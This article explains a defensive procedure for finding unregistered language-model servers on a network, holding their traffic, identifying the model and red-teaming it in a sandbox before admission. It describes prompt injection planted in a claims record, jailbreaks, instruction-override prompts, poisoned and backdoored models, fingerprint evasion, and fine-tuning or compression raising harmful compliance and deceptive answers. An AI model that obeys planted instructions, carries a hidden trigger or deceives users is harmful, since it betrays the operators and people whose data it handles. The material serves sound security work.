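# Testing language models found on a network in a sandbox before they may serve traffic

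## What the procedure does and where it came from

A language model responds to text by generating more text, word by word, using patterns it learned in training. To let others use a model, an organisation runs it on a server and gives it a network address, called a model endpoint, where it accepts prompts (text sent by a user or another program) and returns answers. A developer can easily download a model from a public repository and serve it from a machine inside the company without telling the security team.

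The procedure begins when a network security controller detects an unregistered endpoint. The controller is the central software that keeps the inventory of models, sets network policy and starts tests. It keeps user traffic away from the endpoint and starts a series of attacks on the model in an isolated environment. The results determine whether the model may serve users and behind which filters. A gateway, proxy or firewall, called the enforcement point, applies the decision to live traffic. The procedure combines older practices. Network security teams have long run suspicious files in isolation, and AI developers attack their own models before release.

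### An invented example

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an insurer's controller finds an unregistered server running an open-weight model, one whose trained numerical values (parameters) anyone can download. The model has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Someone in the claims department has fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the insurer's own material and given it one tool, a function the model can call to read claims records. The insurer expects 50,000 prompts a day, 50 of them hostile.

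The fine-tuning matters because it can undo safeguards that the original developer trained into the model. Cisco (2025) claims that fine-tuning makes models three times more susceptible to attacks meant to make them break their rules and over 22 times more likely to produce a harmful response. These are a vendor's figures from a study of Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a current model. They still give the insurer a reason not to rely on test results that others published for the original model.

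### Why packet inspection falls short

A basic firewall filters packets by source, destination, port and protocol, without inspecting their contents. d-Matrix (2026), a maker of AI chips, describes enterprise gateways that end the encrypted connection, inspect the decrypted content and apply policy to it. It lists prompts and answers among the traffic that now commonly passes through them. The insurer's firewall can therefore inspect a prompt.

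It lacks a workable rule for telling legitimate prompts from malicious ones. A claims handler who wants a summary of one file and an attacker who wants every claimant's bank details send the same kind of web request, to the same address, in ordinary words. Signature matching works against malware because known malicious byte sequences recur, but an attacker can reword a request indefinitely. Vassilev, of the US standards institute NIST, argues that the richness of human language makes any check built on a finite set of rules "infinitely ambiguous".

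Vendors have responded by putting a second language model in the traffic path. Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* presents a filter, built with Meta's open-weight Llama models, that blocks harmful prompts at the edge of the network. A filter like this, which sits outside the model it protects, is called a guardrail. Guardrails let some attacks through and stop some harmless prompts, so it helps to know beforehand which attacks the model resists unaided. Vassilev recommends using red teams to look for new hostile prompts, having operators keep guardrails updated, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. He expects these measures to make attacks harder but not to end them.

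### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and red-teaming

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its rules forbid. At the invented insurer, a user might ask for a story that includes a forged repair invoice, and the model might write the invoice.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. The attacker can type it directly or hide it in material the model will read later. For example, a claimant might write an instruction into the free-text field of a claim. When a claims handler asks for a summary days later, the tool fetches the record, and the model follows the claimant's instruction as well as the handler's. A filter that examines only the handler's prompt would miss the attack because that prompt is harmless.

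Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap, since a user can also type an overriding instruction to get a forbidden answer. Cisco's *AI Defense* (2024), the early-access guide to the company's AI security product, lists hostile prompts of both kinds, including requests inside a fictional frame, instructions to ignore earlier instructions, and prompts that point the model to an outside data source with hostile content. A tester can type a jailbreak into the chat, but has to plant a hidden injection in a claims record before anyone asks a question. Cisco warns that tests limited to the chat miss attacks through tools and retrieved documents, because the transcript can look clean while the exploit takes place elsewhere.

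Red-teaming means attacking a system in a structured way to find its weaknesses before real attackers do, which is close to Red Hat's definition. With a language model, much of the work is writing and varying text. NVIDIA sorts the methods into strategies and techniques, such as encoding a request so that it looks different but keeps its meaning. The company says it red-teams its models before release and postpones releasing any that fall short.

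A probe is a test input or scripted conversation. A judge, which may be a rule, a classifier or another language model, decides whether each probe succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of attempts the judge counts as successful, for a stated number of tries and definition of success. If a tester sends 200 probes once each and 14 draw a forbidden answer, the rate is 7%. In the 2024 guide, Cisco counts an attack as successful when the model's response aligns with the attack's intent.

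The hypothetical insurer receives 50 hostile prompts a day, so each percentage point in the attack success rate means one successful attack every two days. This assumes that real attackers succeed as often as the test probes, and a determined attacker may succeed more often.

### Two threats

The procedure addresses two dangers. One is that hostile users may attack a model that its makers built in good faith but that is too easy to manipulate. This weakness lies in how the model responds to language, so testers look for it by sending the model prompts.

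Somebody may also have tampered with the model before it reached the organisation. Palo Alto Networks' *ModeLeak* describes an attacker who uploads a poisoned model to a public repository. A team unknowingly deploys it, and the attacker uses it to copy the organisation's other models out of Google's Vertex AI platform. The security firm Praetorian carried out a related attack using only a self-registered trial account on a machine-learning platform. Its testers deployed a malicious payload disguised as a legitimate model. The attack worked because such platforms have to execute code to run models.

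Someone can also tamper with a model without putting malicious code in its files. NCC Group describes training data that teaches a model to misbehave when it receives a particular input. Unless a tester happens to try that input, the model may respond properly to every test.

The insurer has to inspect a model's files and also probe its behaviour, because a check against one danger gives little protection against the other. Palo Alto Networks promotes both a file scanner and a red-teaming tool in *Solving the AI Black Box Problem with Prisma AIRS 2.0*, and concedes there that an attacker can exploit even a perfectly clean model file. Conversely, a model that refuses every forbidden request may have come in a file that opens a connection to an attacker when the server loads it.

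### The comparison with malware sandboxes

Security teams have handled suspicious files in a similar way for years. A mail gateway holds an unknown attachment, opens it in a disposable virtual machine and records the files it writes, the settings it changes and the addresses it contacts. If the record shows malicious activity, the gateway blocks the attachment and shares the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its bytes, so other gateways can block the file without repeating the test.

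The hold, the isolation and the shared record all carry over to language models. Most of the method also carries over when the model's files contain malicious code, because a payload like the one Praetorian deployed writes files and opens connections as any other program does.

The comparison with malware fails because a language model has no fixed list of behaviours to observe. A program's code limits what it can do, and an analyst can list the operations that count as hostile, even though some malware delays them or hides them from the sandbox. A model produces nothing without a prompt, and the possible prompts are practically unlimited. Many servers also pick words partly at random, so a probe that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. A malicious attachment is the attacker's own tool, whereas a weak model does harm when somebody else finds the words that make it do so, and the tester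 has to guess those words.

A test of a model therefore yields a rate for a given set of probes, whereas a file sandbox can often return a verdict. The rate is also specific to the configuration tested. If the insurer changes the model's standing instructions or gives it a second tool, the old result may no longer apply, even though the hash of the weights stays the same.

### The steps in order

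| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Find | The controller detects a model endpoint missing from its inventory. |
| Hold | The enforcement point keeps user traffic from the model. |
| Identify | The security team establishes which model it is and inspects its files. |
| Isolate | The team runs the model in a sandbox, away from real users, data and systems. |
| Probe | A test program sends attacks and stores the answers. |
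| Score | The judge decides which probes succeeded, and the team works out the attack success rate. |
| List | The team records the weaknesses and adds the successful prompts to a prompt list. |
| Decide | The organisation admits the model, admits it behind guardrails, or refuses it. |
| Retest | The controller starts the tests again after a change or a set interval. |

### Commercial products

Cisco AI Defense comes closest to this sequence. Cisco first presented it on 15 January 2025 and made it generally available that March, according to heise online's *Cisco Live 2025* (2025). Its testing component came from Robust Intelligence, a start-up Cisco bought in September 2024. According to TechTarget's *Cisco AI cybersecurity launch touts shadow AI defense*, Cisco's product chief Jeetu Patel said at the launch that companies take seven to ten weeks on average to validate a model and that Cisco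 could do it within 30 seconds. Chirag Mehta, an analyst at Constellation Research, replied that nobody had yet seen the product's false positives and false negatives and that Cisco would have to prove it worked.

In the 2024 guide, an administrator connects AI Defense to Multicloud Defense, Cisco's security service for cloud networks, which searches the customer's cloud account and lists the models it finds. The administrator selects a model and clicks Validate. The test needs a request template, with a placeholder where AI Defense inserts its attack prompts, and a path to the answer in the server's reply. The test runs immediately and produces an attack success rate.

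That edition discovered only models on Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service. An administrator would have had to register the invented insurer's server by hand, and the test would have covered the model behind the application but not the application itself. Cisco now says it evaluates network traffic to find models in data centres as well as clouds, and its May 2026 data sheet lists Google's and Microsoft's model platforms beside Amazon's. The data sheet also advertises more than 200 attack techniques and threat subcategories, along with guardrails that the product generates for the weaknesses found in each model. Cisco's *AI Defense User Guide* still listed the testing feature as Validation in August 2026, but Cisco has since renamed it AI Red Teaming.

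Cisco's published descriptions do not include an automatic hold, so an administrator still has to act on the test results. The 2024 guide contains no step that withholds traffic until a model passes, and new guardrail policies start out disabled. The 2026 data sheet adds some automation, with a feature for "initiating scans and guardrails for unprotected assets". It also describes automatic blocking, but this is triggered by risk scores from scans of model files, code repositories and the servers that connect models to tools, not by poor red-teaming results. *Cisco AI Defense*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, mentions a readiness score for moving a model into production.

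Other vendors cover parts of the sequence. Palo Alto Networks' *Can Your AI Be Manipulated Into Generating Malware?* (2026) promotes the company's red-teaming tool as a "deployment gate", but the mechanism it describes only tests and reports, and does not stop traffic. The company's *Securing Shadow AI with Cortex Xpanse* covers a separate product that finds unmanaged AI servers. Netskope (2026) tests private models against a library of over 18,000 hostile scenarios before they go live, and connects the tests to developers' software release pipeline. A pipeline can stop a release, but the insurer's unregistered server never went through one. Praetorian sells a service, Guard, that discovers language model services and then tests them, in the same order as the procedure, but does not block their traffic until they pass.

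F5's *Securing the LLM User Experience with an AI Firewall* proposes a control point between applications and models that filters live traffic by applying security rules to prompts. F5 also owns the AI security firm CalypsoAI, but it is unclear whether CalypsoAI's test results can determine whether the control point allows or blocks traffic.

On this evidence, an organisation that wants the whole sequence would have to join the parts itself. Cisco says an API call, a request from one program to another, can start an assessment when a new model enters a company's registry. The organisation would have to add a rule that blocks the model in the meantime, and logic that lifts the block if the result meets a threshold.

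### Patent filings

Web searches turn up no patent filing that claims this exact arrangement of discovering a model, holding it, testing it in a sandbox and then admitting it, though a search of the patent databases might. The nearest filings concern live traffic. Prosecution Insights' *Vulnerabilities and Protections in Large Language Models* reproduces the examination of an application that the security company Zscaler filed in October 2024. The application's main claim covers monitoring a language model inline, detecting an attack and its type, sending a notification and triggering a defence suited to that type. A dependent claim places some of this work in an intermediate system, before the query reaches the model. The examiner rejected all 20 claims on 19 February 2026, finding that an earlier application by an inventor named Mommileti had already disclosed them. The rejection is non-final,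 so Zscaler can still contest it or amend the claims.

Another application in Prosecution Insights' records claims a method that monitors network traffic for a language model's answers and checks them for web addresses. Like Zscaler's, it applies to a model that is already serving users.

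## Finding models on the network and holding their traffic

The controller can hold traffic only for models it has found, and every discovery method misses some kinds of endpoint. An organisation usually needs at least two methods, one to suggest candidates and another to confirm that they are models.

### Cloud inventories and network logs

Cloud providers keep a record of what each customer runs, and a controller with read access to the account can query it. Cisco says its inventory tool flags recent changes, so an administrator can look at new models first. Querying the record works well for model services that the provider manages. If a developer rents an ordinary virtual machine and installs a model on it, the record may show only a virtual machine. The record also omits servers in the company's own building.

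Flow logs record which machine connected to which, on what port, and how much data passed. DNS logs record the names machines looked up before connecting. Both cover any machine whose traffic crosses the logging point, including machines the IT department does not manage.

Network logs are most useful for finding models hosted by outside providers, because the name a machine looks up often identifies the service. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes an open-source detector for unapproved AI agents, which are programs that carry out actions chosen by a model. Its catalogue has 184 entries for model services, including resellers and relays that give access to a provider under another name. New services appear constantly, so any such catalogue goes out of date. Network logs also don't record which program opened a connection, so an approved application and an unapproved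 script that call the same provider look identical.

A server inside the company has no well-known name to match, so the remaining clues are its port and its traffic pattern. Many models stream their answers in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. *NetEcho* (2025) explains that each piece can travel in its own encrypted record, and an observer can read the record's length without decrypting it. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) uses packet sizes, timing and order to tell one language model from another. Picking out a model from all the other traffic on a company network is a different and probably harder task. Some providers pad their packets or put several tokens in each one, which makes the pattern harder to recognize. The traffic pattern is therefore a reason to look more closely at a server, but a weak basis for cutting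 it off.

### Reading decrypted requests

An enforcement point that decrypts traffic can look for signs of a model in the requests and responses. Many model servers copy OpenAI's interface, in which a request goes to a path ending in `/chat/completions` and contains the model's name and a list of messages. The server often streams its response.

Cloudflare (2025) describes how it turned such marks into a detection rule. The company runs a reverse proxy, which receives requests on behalf of its customers' websites and passes them on. Its engineers first searched for the standard chat paths and found only a few matches in their global traffic. They then searched for the response header used for event streams, which found more endpoints but missed the many applications that return a whole answer at once in JSON, a common data format.

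Speed was more informative. Most endpoints that the engineers knew to be models took over a second to respond, and most others took less. Response size divided by response time separated the two groups, though size alone did not. Of the model endpoints, 80% returned less than 4 kilobytes per second.

About 3% of all responses on Cloudflare's network were that slow, and the engineers doubted that models had produced them all. The slow group included device health checks, database-style queries and programs that generate QR codes or invoices. A chatbot's answers vary widely in length, unlike invoices made from one template, so Cloudflare removed endpoints whose response size barely changed. It also removed those that matched other patterns it knew to be false alarms, and labelled the remaining endpoints, about 30,000, `cf-llm`.

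The post gives no error rate for the finished rule. The speed threshold alone would miss a fifth of the known model endpoints. Cloudflare has since added to the rule, and its February 2026 product brief, *AI Security for Apps*, claims hundreds of heuristics. According to Cloudflare's *Get started* guide, the product scans prompts for attacks only on endpoints that carry the label, so a model the rule misses has no guardrail until an administrator adds the label by hand.

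Standard paths may work better for finding models inside a company than they did for Cloudflare. *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers*, a study by Cisco's Talos threat research group, found that 88.89% of the endpoints used OpenAI-style paths. The results probably differ because Cloudflare mostly handles finished applications, whose developers choose their own paths, while Talos examined the serving software directly. A server that someone in a claims department set up quickly is more like the ones Talos examined.

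### Scanning ports and monitoring hosts

A scanner connects to each address and port and examines the reply. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, uses port 11434 by default. Two other model-serving programs, vLLM and LM Studio, default to 8000 and 1234. Ordinary web services also use port 8000, so the scanner has to check what kind of program replied.

Ollama is easy to recognise. It returns a fixed text that names the program, and it lists the installed models at `/api/tags` without requiring a password. The vLLM signature in *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), an internet-wide scanning study, is less distinctive. It starts from a "Not Found" message that many unrelated Python services also return, and needs a further search for the program's name.

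A scan limited to default ports misses many servers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), which draws on the company's scans of all 65,535 ports, found over 25% of Ollama servers on a port other than the default, 11434. Even a full scan misses machines that are switched off, servers behind a local firewall and programs that accept connections only from their own machine. Ollama is one of these programs when installed directly, according to *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The official Docker image, a packaged version that many tutorials recommend, accepts connections from other machines by default.

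Monitoring software on the machine itself can find a model that no network scan can reach. Canale and Soulis's detector, for example, looks for a program that listens on a known model port or loads a known library for running models. They tested it on one Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 ordinary workloads, and repeated the test five times.

The workloads included "behavioural twins", programs that act exactly like an agent but connect to a service with no AI in it. Two simple rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. The detector, which also checks the identity of the remote service, flagged none of them, and in most runs it found every agent. It caught an intermittently running agent in only about one scan in three, and it missed agents inside WSL 2, a Linux environment within Windows. The authors consider the test too small to rank detectors.

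The larger problem for the procedure is that somebody has to install the monitoring software. A person who sets up a server without telling the security team has probably not installed the software either.

### How many model servers are exposed

Several groups have counted Ollama servers that anyone on the internet can reach. Talos found servers with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and sent each one a harmless test question to check whether it answered without a login. Censys took a one-day snapshot from its own scans. SentinelLABS and Censys followed servers for 293 days in their joint project, *Silent Brothers*. Xu and colleagues scanned every public IPv4 address once a day for a year. In April 2026, the blogger insecurestack repeated the Shodan count for *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026).

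| Source | Design | Servers found |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Shodan search, September 2025 | 1,139, of which 214 had a model that responded |
| Censys | One-day snapshot, September 2025 | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys; 1,500 answered a prompt |
| SentinelLABS | Repeated scans over 293 days | 175,108 in total, with a persistent core of 23,000 |
| Xu and colleagues | Daily scans of port 11434, February 2025 to February 2026 | 152,137 addresses in total; 13,254 on an average day |
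| insecurestack | Shodan search, April 2026 | Over 25,000 |

The two largest figures are running totals. Xu and colleagues saw 26.4% of their addresses on only one day, and half on five days or fewer. Each day, about 775 addresses appeared and 761 disappeared. A machine that receives a new address is counted again, so the total overstates the number of machines. SentinelLABS saw 36% of its hosts only once, while 13% of hosts accounted for nearly 76% of the observations.

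Honeypots, fake servers that security researchers set up to attract attackers, also inflate the counts. They often appear to run dozens of services at once. When Censys excluded hosts with more than 45 services, its count fell by half.

The lowest figure, Talos's count of 1,139 servers, mainly reflects gaps in Shodan's index. Censys found 10,600 in the same month after removing decoys, and the daily count in Xu and colleagues' study never fell below its starting level of 10,473. These gaps undermine insecurestack's comparison of the two Shodan counts. The blogger accepts that Shodan has become better at recognising Ollama but argues that this cannot explain a 22-fold rise. Xu and colleagues, who used one method throughout, measured growth of 53% over a year. The two Shodan searches may also differ, since Talos's example query is limited to port 11434 and insecurestack's has no port filter.

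SentinelLABS also reports that over 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, and it ranks tool-enabled servers that require no login as the most severe risk it found. However, a host can advertise tool calling when nobody has connected a tool to it, because Ollama's metadata lists what a model supports, while the program that sends a request normally supplies the tools.

None of these studies measures unregistered models inside companies. An outside scanner cannot reach a server behind a company firewall, and it usually cannot tell who operates the servers it does reach. As insecurestack points out, a rented machine in a German data centre could be running a student's project or processing customer data for a regulated firm.

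Surveys of companies mostly do not measure how many model servers are missing from a company's inventory. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 IBM study of organisations that had suffered a data breach. One in five reported a breach involving shadow AI, meaning AI that staff use without approval, and only 37% had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI. That sample is not typical of companies, and shadow AI includes employees pasting text into public chatbots. Canale and Soulis also cite a vendor's estimate that security teams know of roughly a third of the AI in their organisations. The estimate is based on customers of the vendor's own discovery service and does not count model servers separately. A company that wants this number will have to scan its own network and compare the results with its inventory.

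### Ways to hold traffic

Measured comparisons of hold designs are hard to find, so the choice rests mainly on how each design works.

Under default-deny, the enforcement point passes traffic only to registered endpoints, so a new model can't serve users before anyone notices it. The strict version refuses connections to any unregistered server, which requires a complete inventory of ordinary services as well as models. A looser version refuses only requests that look like model traffic, so it is only as accurate as its detection rule.

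The controller can move the server to a quarantine segment, a part of the network that only the testers can reach. This works on encrypted traffic and on any port, because it doesn't require reading the requests. The segment can also stop the server from opening outward connections, which matters if its files contain malicious code. However, everything else on the machine goes offline too.

A blocking proxy refuses requests to the model and leaves other services on the machine alone. It can return an error message that gives the reason and a person to contact, so users don't mistake the block for a fault. The proxy has to block management commands as well as chat. Ollama deletes a model on request without requiring a password, which insecurestack confirmed on their own server. Other commands install a new model or create one with different standing instructions. If the hold leaves these commands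 open, somebody could replace the model after the test and before admission.

An egress block, in which the firewall refuses outgoing connections to a provider, suits models hosted by others, where the organisation has no server to isolate. The block would also stop approved applications that use the same provider, so the organisation has to exempt them, for example by sending their requests through a gateway that the firewall recognises. It also has to cover resellers and relays, which offer the same models under other names. The block has no effect on a model that runs locally.

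Quarantine is the safest of these options for an unregistered internal server that only runs the model. If the server also runs something the business needs, a proxy is better, provided that all traffic to the model passes through it.

### New models and models already in use

Holding a model delays its owner if nobody uses it yet, but causes an outage if it already serves people, possibly in a process that the security team did not know about. If validation takes weeks, few departments will accept the outage.

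Before holding traffic to a model already in use, the team should find out who depends on it. Flow logs show which machines connect to the server, but one day's log can miss a monthly job. In the meantime, the team can refuse new users, keep serving existing ones, start recording prompts, and withdraw the model's access to tools and data. A successful prompt injection can then still distort an answer, but it cannot fetch records through those tools. Some findings, such as signs of an attack in progress or a server that strangers on the internet can use, justify an immediate hold despite the outage.

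Canale and Soulis prefer to inform users instead of blocking them. Their detector shows a notice that the user must acknowledge, because they argue that blocking without visibility pushes people towards channels that are harder to observe. This is sensible for a tool that an employee runs for personal use. It is less convincing for a shared server, because the people whose data the model handles have not seen the notice and did not choose the risk. Using both a notice and a hold works better there than using a notice alone.

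### Failing closed or open

The enforcement point also needs a rule for when it has no decision to apply, perhaps because the controller is offline or a test has crashed. It can either fail closed, which means refusing the traffic, or fail open, which means letting it through.

Failing closed keeps an untested model away from users even when the security system breaks down. It also gives attackers less reason to overload the controller, since doing so won't get an untested model admitted. However, one faulty controller can interrupt every service that depends on it, and an attacker could cause that interruption deliberately. Repeated outages also lead developers to route their traffic around the gateway. Failing open avoids these problems but leaves users unprotected when the security system fails.

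Much of this conflict goes away if the enforcement point stores the controller's last decision for each model. When the controller is offline, admitted models continue to run and held models stay held. Only models without a decision need a default, and failing closed is the better choice for them because few people depend on them yet. A company might make an exception for a model that has no tools and handles only public information.

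Every hold should have a deadline, because a hold with no end becomes a ban that nobody decided on. What happens at the deadline matters more than how long the hold lasts. If the model is admitted automatically, a testing backlog can let it through untested. It is safer to have a named manager decide whether to admit the model, refuse it or extend the hold. Each exception also needs an owner, a list of permitted users and an expiry date.

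### Failures and their signs

The most serious failure is a route to the model that bypasses the gateway. Two machines on the same part of the network can often connect directly, and a user with a login on the server can open a tunnel to the model. Signs of such a route include connections in the flow logs to the model's port from machines other than the gateway, and requests in the server's log that the gateway never passed. On Ollama, `/api/ps` lists the models in memory. If a model keeps loading during a hold and the testers are not using it, someone else probably is.

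If the gateway cannot decrypt a connection, a proxy that blocks by path cannot read the path, and the request goes through. The gateway's log will then show encrypted connections to the server but no readable requests. A rule that blocks the server's address and port still works.

Some models are built into another product. A claims-management system might include an assistant that writes summaries, with the model running on the same server or at the vendor's data centre. Cloudflare's *Endpoint labels* defines `cf-llm` to include services that a language model powers only in part. A product may contain a model if one of its functions responds slowly and with answers of varying length, or if its server begins contacting a model provider after an update. If the product allows that function to be switched off, the team should hold it alone, because holding the whole claims server, for example,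 would stop all claims work.

The reverse error is to hold an ordinary service that only resembles a model. This is likely to happen with slow report generators and web services on port 8000. Such a service usually has no list of models to return and cannot answer a simple question in plain language, so a controller that requires one of these responses before a hold will cause fewer needless outages. A model behind a login would also fail this check, so a person should review cases where the server requires a password.

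### The insurer's server

The invented insurer's cloud inventory does not list the server because it is in the claims department's office. The flow log shows several office computers connecting to port 11434 on a machine missing from the inventory. The controller scans the machine, receives Ollama's standard reply and retrieves a list containing one model. The insurer's monitoring software is not installed on the machine.

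A few claims handlers already use the model in a trial. It will receive the 50,000 prompts a day only if the insurer opens it to everyone, so holding its traffic now would affect only those few handlers, who can go back to reading the files themselves. The model can also read claims records, which makes delaying the hold riskier. The security team therefore decides to hold the model's traffic immediately.

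The machine does nothing else, so the controller moves it to a quarantine segment. The team also suspends the account that the tool uses to read claims records, in case somebody finds another way to the server. The claims manager receives a notice with the reason for the hold and a deadline of five working days, after which the head of security has to decide.

The next morning, the flow log shows that the segment blocked one connection attempt from an office computer to the server. The attempt came from a script that a claims handler had written to summarise new files overnight. The team adds the script to its list of uses that an admission decision will have to cover. The model list gives only a name that someone in the department made up, so the team still has to find out which model it is holding.

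## Identifying the model and inspecting its files

The security team identifies the model before attacking it because somebody may have already tested it. If the model is a well-known release, the team can look up published attacks and their results. Those findings apply only to the configuration that produced them, so the team also needs to know the model's numerical precision, standing instructions, tools and serving software.

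A model's identity also matters when a weakness is found in another model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, consider an organisation whose audit finds a problem in a base model. It must then find every other model it uses that derives from that base, often without reliable records.

### The name the server reports

Ollama lists its models by name, but anyone can rename a model, as the claims department did. The server also reports the model's architecture, size and precision, which come from the file's metadata. These details help narrow the search, although whoever made the file could have altered them.

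Asking the model for its name is also unreliable. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) tested 42 models in *LLMmap*, and only one, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, gave its exact version. Most correct answers named only the model family. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct identified itself as GPT-3, and Qwen2-7B-Instruct named DeepMind as its maker. Wrong answers usually come from training on text that other models produced, typically OpenAI's. An operator can also put a false name in the standing instructions.

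### Recognising a model by its answers

Fingerprinting identifies a model by comparing its answers with those of known models. For LLMmap, Pasquini and colleagues assembled about 50 candidate questions. Some ask who created the model or when its training data ends. Others mix several languages, or request something harmful because models word their refusals differently. A good question draws different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model under different system prompts. A search then picked the eight questions that worked best together.

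The tester sends the eight questions and collects the answers. An existing language model converts each question and answer into a list of numbers, and a small neural network uses these lists to pick the most likely of the 42 models. The researchers trained the network on answers each model gave under 75 combinations of standing instructions, randomness settings and surrounding software. They tested it on combinations not used in training.

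The network identified the right model 95.3% of the time, and three questions were enough to reach 90% accuracy. It did worst on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mainly because it confused that model with closely related models such as Smaug, a fine-tuned version of it.

This network can identify only models from its training set. A second version stores a signature for each known model, so a tester can add a model without retraining the network. It was correct 81.2% of the time on models it had not trained on, provided their signatures were in the database.

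The insurer's model has no signature in any database because somebody fine-tuned it privately. LLMmap could at best identify a closely related model. The team learns more by asking which base model the insurer's model came from.

### Tracing a fine-tuned model to its base

Nikolić and colleagues send short random prompts to the unknown model and to a candidate base model, and count how often both produce the same next token. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the test also compares the unknown model with several unrelated ones, and reports a match only if it agrees significantly more often with the candidate than with any of them. On more than 600 models, 90–95% of the reported matches were correct, and the test found 80–90% of the true ones. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, half as many as the insurer's.

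*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to test whether an unknown model shares an origin with a candidate base model. The tester puts 3,000 questions to the base and keeps 40 on which it firmly chooses a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely chooses. An unusual mistake that both models make suggests a common origin more strongly than a shared correct answer, which they may give only because both know the subject. The tester then puts the 40 questions to the unknown model, with the options in different orders, and counts how often it makes the same mistakes. This takes 38 seconds.

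The researchers tested 770 pairs of models, including fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma found 87.8% of related pairs, LLMmap found 10.2%, and the method from Nikolić and colleagues found 19.4%. Much of this gap arose because half the base models received plain text while many of the suspects received prompts in a chat format, which badly affected the older methods. When both sides received plain text, Stemma found 89.8% and the best other method found 81.6%.

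If the team compares its model with 50 unrelated bases at a 1% false-alarm rate, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false match, assuming the errors are independent. The architecture and size in the file's metadata can shorten the list of candidates. Zhang and colleagues advise against relying on the score alone.

Neither study tested a model whose owner was trying to disguise it. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) shows that a determined adversary can defeat most existing fingerprinting schemes. An employee who set up a server for convenience probably hasn't tried to disguise the model, but somebody who planted one might have.

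Other methods need more information. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, rely on the fact that models tend to remember text from late in training better than earlier text. They found strong statistical links to the base model for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. A tester needs to know the order of the base model's training data, which developers seldom publish. *SELF* (2025) computes a fingerprint from the model's weights. The fingerprint of Llama-2-7B stayed close to the original even after fine-tuning that badly damaged the model. The insurer could use such a method because it has the files.

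### File hashes and signatures

With access to the files, the team can also run the strongest check, which is to compare each file's hash with those that model publishers list. If two hashes match, the files are identical for all practical purposes. The team should start with this check and use fingerprinting only if it finds no match.

Any change to a file changes its hash, so a mismatch could mean either a light fine-tune or an unrelated model. Some fine-tuning methods store their changes in a small separate file called an adapter, so the base file still matches. If somebody has merged the adapter into the base or compressed the result, nothing matches, and the team needs the training records or a fingerprint to identify the model.

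A valid digital signature shows who signed a model's files and that nobody has changed them since. The publisher signs a list of the files' hashes with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. The signed statement can also name the base model and the training data. A signature does not show that the model is safe, because a careless publisher can sign a flawed one.

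### Deciding which models belong to one class

A model class is a group of models expected to share weaknesses. Grouping models by their base model is a sensible start, because descendants inherit most of their training from it. However, descendants of one base can differ widely. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines small models on Hugging Face, a large public repository, including models for coding, cybersecurity and filtering harmful text, and others trained on harmful data or altered to stop refusing requests.

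The controller can define a class by its base model and record how each member was fine-tuned, whether its refusals were removed, and how much it was compressed. The class helps the team choose its first probes, because attack prompts often transfer between related models. But the team cannot infer a model's attack success rate from its class, because these changes can alter that rate considerably.

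### How fine-tuning changes resistance

*SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant made by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The model's medical test score barely changed, but its refusal rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data is harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an earlier study in which Llama-2-7B-chat lost some of its safety training after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. Larger models can be affected too. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, medical fine-tuning lowered the safety score of Qwen3-8B from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of Qwen3-32B from 6.40 to 4.85.

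Fine-tuning sometimes makes a model safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its original, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. The team therefore can't adjust a published safety result for fine-tuning by subtracting a standard penalty.

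### How compression changes resistance

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared 16-bit Qwen3 models with three compressed versions: INT8, which uses 8 bits per weight; INT4, which uses 4; and AWQ, which usually also uses 4 and tries to preserve the weights that matter most.

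| Version | Qwen3-4B: harmful requests fulfilled | Qwen3-4B: deceptive answers | Qwen3-1.7B: harmful requests fulfilled | Qwen3-1.7B: incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 14.7% | 42.7% | 56.7% | 3.1% |
| INT8 | 13.3% | 47.0% | 59.8% | 3.8% |
| AWQ | 11.0% | 45.3% | 60.2% | 7.6% |
| INT4 | 19.0% | 53.7% | 77.6% | 42.0% |

INT4 did the most damage on every measure. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the rise in deceptive answers is fairly convincing, but each test used only 300 prompts, so the rise from 14.7% to 19.0% could be chance. The large rise for the smaller model is hard to interpret because 42% of its INT4 answers were repetitive nonsense, some of which the judge may have counted as compliance.

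Agnihotri and colleagues also searched for attack text that would work on the INT4 version of Qwen3-4B but fail on the original. The text widened the gap in harmful compliance between the two versions from 8.2 to 13.6 percentage points, mostly by making the original refuse more often. An attack that fails on the original in tests may therefore still work on the compressed version.

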